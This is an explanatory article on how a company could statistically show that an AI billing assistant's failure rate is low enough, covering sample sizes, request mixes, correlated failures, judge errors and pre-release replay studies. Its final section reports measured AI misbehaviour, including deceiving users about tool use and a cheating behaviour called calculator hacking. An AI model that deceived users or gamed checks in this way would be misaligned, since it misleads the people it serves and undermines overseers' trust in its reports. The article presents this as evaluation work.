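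## Showing that a failure rate is low enough

Suppose the company now wants the assistant to settle billing disputes without an employee reading its replies first. The assistant may well be good enough, but the company can't know that from a few impressive demonstrations, and collecting proper evidence can take far longer than building the service.

### Finding faults and measuring how often they strike

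Testers do two jobs, which Zhao calls debug testing and acceptance testing. In debug testing, they pick hard, odd or suspicious cases to try to make the system fail, so that developers can fix the causes. In acceptance testing, they give the system the requests that customers would send and estimate how often it fails.

The number of faults in a system is a poor guide to its reliability, because some faults almost never cause a failure. Adams studied nine large IBM software products in 1984 and found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

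Testers can still use failures found on hard cases to estimate the failure rate in real use if they know how common those cases are there. Suppose plan-change questions make up 10% of the company's requests but half of a 400-conversation test. The assistant fails in 12 of the 200 plan-change conversations and 2 of the other 200. The raw failure rate is 3.5%, but weighting each group by its share of real requests gives 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%. Weighting can't correct for kinds of request that nobody tested.

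### How many conversations are enough

Zhao works through a claim for a billing assistant like this one. The company accepts a version of the service only if the company can show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations contain a serious failure. The 2.5% is illustrative. "With 95% confidence" means that a service whose true failure rate was 2.5% or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

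If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The company needs the smallest n for which 0.975ⁿ is at most 0.05, which is 119. For small failure rates, n is close to 3 divided by the rate. The last column of the table assumes that a person spends five minutes judging each conversation and works 1,800 hours a year.

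| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations needed, with no failures | One person's reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 14 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 140,000 years |

These are the smallest tests that can support each claim, and a good service can easily fail them. If the assistant's true failure rate is 1%, well below the limit, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 119 conversations without a failure. A longer test can allow one failure in 188 conversations, two in 250, or six in 471. A service with a 1% failure rate passes the 471-conversation test about 80% of the time, so the company would pay for four times as much testing mainly to avoid rejecting a good service.

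In Zhao's example, the testers estimate a failure rate of 1.8%, with an upper confidence bound of 2.9%. The service isn't accepted because the bound is above the 2.5% limit, even though the estimate is below it and the service may well be acceptable. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. If the observed rate stayed the same, the company would need about 1,400 conversations in total to bring the bound below the limit.

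The company also has to set the test's size in advance and count every attempt. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 2.5%, and after each failed test the developers make a change that has no effect and try another 119 conversations. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%.

### The mix of requests

The mix of requests in a test matters more for some models than for others. Swapping two reading tests' shares of the questions lowered GPT-4o's average from 84% to 62%, because it scored only 55.2% on one of them. The scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same tests, so the same swap would lower its average only from about 89% to 85%. A company that doesn't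 know what its customers will ask takes less of a risk with a model that scores similarly across different kinds of request.

The 55.2% may be a mistake. In the paper's table of results, GPT-4o comes last of four models on that test, 27 points behind the next, but the description of the plotted results puts it second. The arithmetic of mixes is the same whatever the true score was.

The company can estimate its operational profile from records of past conversations, but these cover only what customers asked the old service, and people may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't have phoned about. When the frequencies are uncertain, Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible mixes. In the example with the weighted test, if plan-change questions could be anything from 10% to 40% of requests, the estimated failure rate runs from 1.5% to 3%. If the failure rates in the two groups really are 6%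 and 1%, more test conversations of the same kinds won't bring the top of that range below 2.5%. The company would have to find out more about how often customers ask about plan changes, or improve the answers to those questions.

A profile that lists only topics also misses differences in wording. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of conversations when customers use the price list's terms, and in 7% when they don't. If 30% of customers use other words, the real failure rate is 2.8%. Testers who write every question in the price list's terms would measure 1%.

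Model-generated paraphrases aren't enough, because nobody knows how often customers would use them. Zhao proposes learning the frequencies from how people write, including how they edit their own requests, and then checking whether this model of wording predicts failures in later use.

### Conversations that fail together

The formula that gives 119 conversations assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Replies within a conversation break this assumption, because the model's earlier mistakes become part of the input for its later replies. Separate conversations can break it too. If the search index is out of date one morning, everyone who asks about fees that morning may get the same wrong answer.

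Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent observations the data are worth. For N replies in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between replies in the same group,

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A correlation of 0 means the replies in a group are unrelated, and 1 means they all succeed or fail together. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, 2,000 replies give about as much information as 714 independent ones. If none of the 2,000 failed, the company could rule out a failure rate above roughly 0.42%, instead of the 0.15% it would get by treating them all as independent.

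Collecting more replies from the same groups helps very little. At a correlation of 0.2, a group of any size gives no more information than five independent replies, so 200 groups give no more than 1,000 would. The company would do better to sample more customers on more days. For similar reasons, Kelly and colleagues calculated the margins of error for Humanity's First Exam by resampling whole families of related prompts rather than single prompts.

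### Errors by the failure judge

With thousands of conversations to assess, the company will probably use a model as the failure judge. If the judge catches a share d of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good conversations, then

measured failure rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a service's true failure rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 3% of good conversations. Out of 1,000 conversations, it flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 30 good ones, so the measured rate is 3.9%. The service appears to be far over the 2.5% limit when it is well within it. A judge can also make a service look better than it is. If it misses half of all failures and never flags a good conversation, a true rate of 4% is measured as 2%.

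In principle the company can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

The answer depends heavily on f, which the company also has to estimate. Suppose people check 500 good conversations and find that the judge flagged 15 of them. That is 3%, but the true share could plausibly be from about 1.7% to 4.9%. With a measured rate of 3.9%, the formula gives a true failure rate of about 2.5% if f is 1.7%, and a negative failure rate if f is 4.9%. So even after 500 careful checks, the company could not tell whether its service meets the limit.

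It makes more sense to have people review every flagged conversation, about 39 in 1,000 here, and discard the false alarms. They also need to read a random sample of the unflagged ones to look for missed failures. If they read 299 and find no serious failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged conversations contain one.

Evaluators sometimes don't check the answers that a judge marked correct. The audit of the judge in Humanity's First Exam examined only answers marked wrong, so it gives no estimate of how many wrong answers the judge accepted. Agreement between two judges isn't a substitute for this check, because the judges may share a bias, as Zhao points out. Customer complaints are a biased sample of errors, since people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

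### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Software engineers confronted the bottom rows of the table long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long run without failures shows about the future. For an observer with no other information about a program, they derived

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

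where t₀ is the length of the failure-free run so far. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. To get an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, someone would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can start from a more favourable assumption, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that assumption. To conclude from a thousand-hour test that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, the observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins. A record of good engineering doesn't justify such a strong belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a development method that has succeeded in all of ten projects, and about which nothing else is known, has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next.

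Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

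Running many copies is much easier for a chatbot than for flight hardware, so computing time may no longer be the main obstacle, but the failure judge is still a major one. If real failures occur once in a billion conversations and the judge wrongly flags one good conversation in 10,000, it will raise about 100,000 false alarms for every real failure. Conversations with the simulated customers would also have to include the bizarre situations that cause such failures, in the right proportions, which nobody can know before the situations have occurred.

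Butler and Finelli identify one theoretical exception, a system that rarely has to act but is quick to test. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The exception doesn't apply to a busy billing assistant, because it receives inputs far more often.

#### Repairs and backup systems

Fixing every failure that testers find makes software more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, its estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

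Combining two systems can make a low failure rate quicker to show, but, as with any second check, only if the two fail independently. Suppose an assistant makes a disastrous refund once in 1,000 cases and a second model misses one such mistake in 1,000. The company could test both figures in a few weeks. If that condition holds, multiplying them gives a combined failure rate of one in a million.

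Separately written programs do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is likely to make several versions fail at once, as the hard prompts in Humanity's First Exam did.

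Testing may not reveal that two programs' failures are related. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and engineers could easily conclude that the programs were independent. They would then underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of a thousand.

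Safety standards partly reflect these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC's functional safety standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but notes that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Guidance for British nuclear plants in the early 1990s took a more practical approach, requiring operators to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, whatever the evidence, and to use separate protection where they needed greater reliability.

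The billing company can do the same by setting a fixed limit in the payment software. It then doesn't need to test whether the assistant would ever pay a customer £1 million, which testing could never rule out.

### When an update makes old evidence obsolete

Even if the assistant passes, an update to the model, its instructions or how requests are routed to different models can make the result obsolete.

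The company may not make the change itself. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing the prompts for Humanity's First Exam in the summer of 2026. Before they began the final evaluation, Google retired the model and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left 3.5 Flash out of the results. A business in the same position would have had test evidence for a model it could no longer use, even if it had not changed its own software.

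Changes outside the service matter too. A price rise alters the mix of requests, and a stricter marking guide raises the measured failure rate even if the assistant's answers stay the same. Zhao therefore wants evaluators to give the judge and its marking guide their own version numbers, so that nobody mistakes a change in the measurement for a change in the service.

A repair can make the service worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be a long failure-free run afterwards. In some large systems, the next repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. A similar risk applies when developers correct an assistant's bad answer by adding a sentence to its instructions, because that sentence is also included in every other conversation.

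Evidence from the old version can still reduce the testing an update needs. Suppose earlier tests showed, with 95% confidence, that the old version failed in fewer than 1% of conversations. The company gives 299 representative requests to both versions and finds none that the old version handled correctly and the new one got wrong. It can then be 95% confident that the update added failures to fewer than 1% of conversations. Either bound could be wrong, so the two results together give at least 90% confidence, rather than 95%, that the new version fails in fewer than 2% of conversations. The comparison depends on customers' requests staying much the same.

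### Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Zhao's main proposal is to replace a model's permanent score with a dated record of a specific claim. The record lists the customers, the service version, the failures that count, the judge, the statistical result, a review date and the changes that require an earlier review. Completing it takes six linked tasks: defining the claim, estimating the mix of requests, calibrating the judge, modelling variation in wording, allowing for dependence, and combining these into a bound.

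Most of these methods are old and well understood individually, but Zhao acknowledges that nobody has validated the combination. It also isn't yet clear whether two independent assessors would interpret the same claim the same way. The framework doesn't cover agents, whose earlier actions change the conditions for later ones. For now, its list of questions may be its most useful part, because a company that can't fill in the record learns that it can't support its claim.

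Between full tests, a company can monitor a random sample of real conversations. Suppose employees review 200 a week, the normal failure rate is 1%, and six or more failures in a week trigger an alarm. A false alarm will occur about once a year. If an update raises the failure rate to 3%, the chance that the alarm goes off is about 55% in the first week and 80% within two weeks. At 10,000 conversations a week, that update causes 200 extra serious failures each week it goes unnoticed.

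A staged release limits this damage by giving a new version to a few customers first. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with conversations in place of hours, can help the company decide how quickly to expand. After 1,000 conversations without a serious failure, the chance of no serious failure is about 91% for the next 100, 50% for the next 1,000 and 9% for the next 10,000. The company doesn't find out any faster whether a version is bad, but fewer customers use it in the meantime. If the company updates the assistant every week, it may never get any version past the first stage.

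#### Bayesian estimates

Bayesian methods combine test results with what the assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, then after 119 conversations without a failure, the probability that the rate is below 2.5% is 95.2%, almost the same answer as before. If the assessor starts with confidence equivalent to 60 earlier successes, 60 fewer tests are enough. This is sensible if those successes came from a similar service, but an optimistic company could easily use it to skip half of its testing.

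Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a method, HIP-LLM, designed to guard against this. The assessor enters a range of starting beliefs and gets back a range of results. The method also groups related tasks, such as two kinds of programming, so that evidence about one informs the estimate for the other. It then weights the groups by the operational profile.

The method estimates the chance that the next n tasks will all succeed, which is closer to what a company wants to know than an average. With no prior information and a single kind of task, that chance after N successes and no failures is

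(N + 1) / (N + 1 + n)

A billing assistant that has passed the 119-conversation test therefore has only about a 55% chance of handling the next 100 conversations without a serious failure.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the right mix of requests, its central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, while a much simpler Bayesian model gave 57.8%. With 19,000 tasks and a slightly wrong mix, HIP-LLM was off by about one percentage point and the simpler model by about 0.3 points.

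Some of the published figures must also be wrong. In two of the three tests with 19,000 tasks, HIP-LLM's central estimates lie entirely below its own 90% intervals, which is mathematically impossible. The experiments with real models used the sizes of benchmark datasets as a stand-in for customers' requests, so they don't show that the method can predict failures in real use. The method also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. HIP-LLM's way of expressing uncertainty is attractive, but there is little evidence so far that its estimates are better.

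#### Replaying real conversations

The remedy with the best evidence from actual use comes from OpenAI. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model counted the replies that contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers measured the same misbehaviour in real traffic and compared it with their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

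When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as often as coin tosses would. The difficult prompts also came from real conversations, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models misbehaved on them. The difference in accuracy is direct evidence for Zhao's distinction between tests that find faults and tests that measure how often faults occur.

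The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. For 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts based on replays were closer to the actual rate than an assumption that nothing would change, but on average they were no better. The forecast for a form of cheating known as calculator hacking was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error.

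Most of the largest errors arose because the replay environment differed from the real one, for example in how tools behaved. Changes in what users asked contributed less. Without the differences in environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues consider the mismatch a fixable engineering problem, and early results with simulated tools support them. Until it is fixed, a company whose assistant relies on a live account database can't count on a replay to reproduce the assistant's failures.

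The study measured misbehaviour, not the accuracy of ordinary answers, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. OpenAI now uses such replays in its safety reviews before release. Outsiders can't easily check the forecasts because, as OpenAI acknowledges, laboratories usually can't share private conversations. Replays of WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave weaker but informative predictions. The billing company doesn't need a public substitute because, subject to privacy rules, it can replay last month's disputes with each new version, and its employees can look up the right answer to each one.
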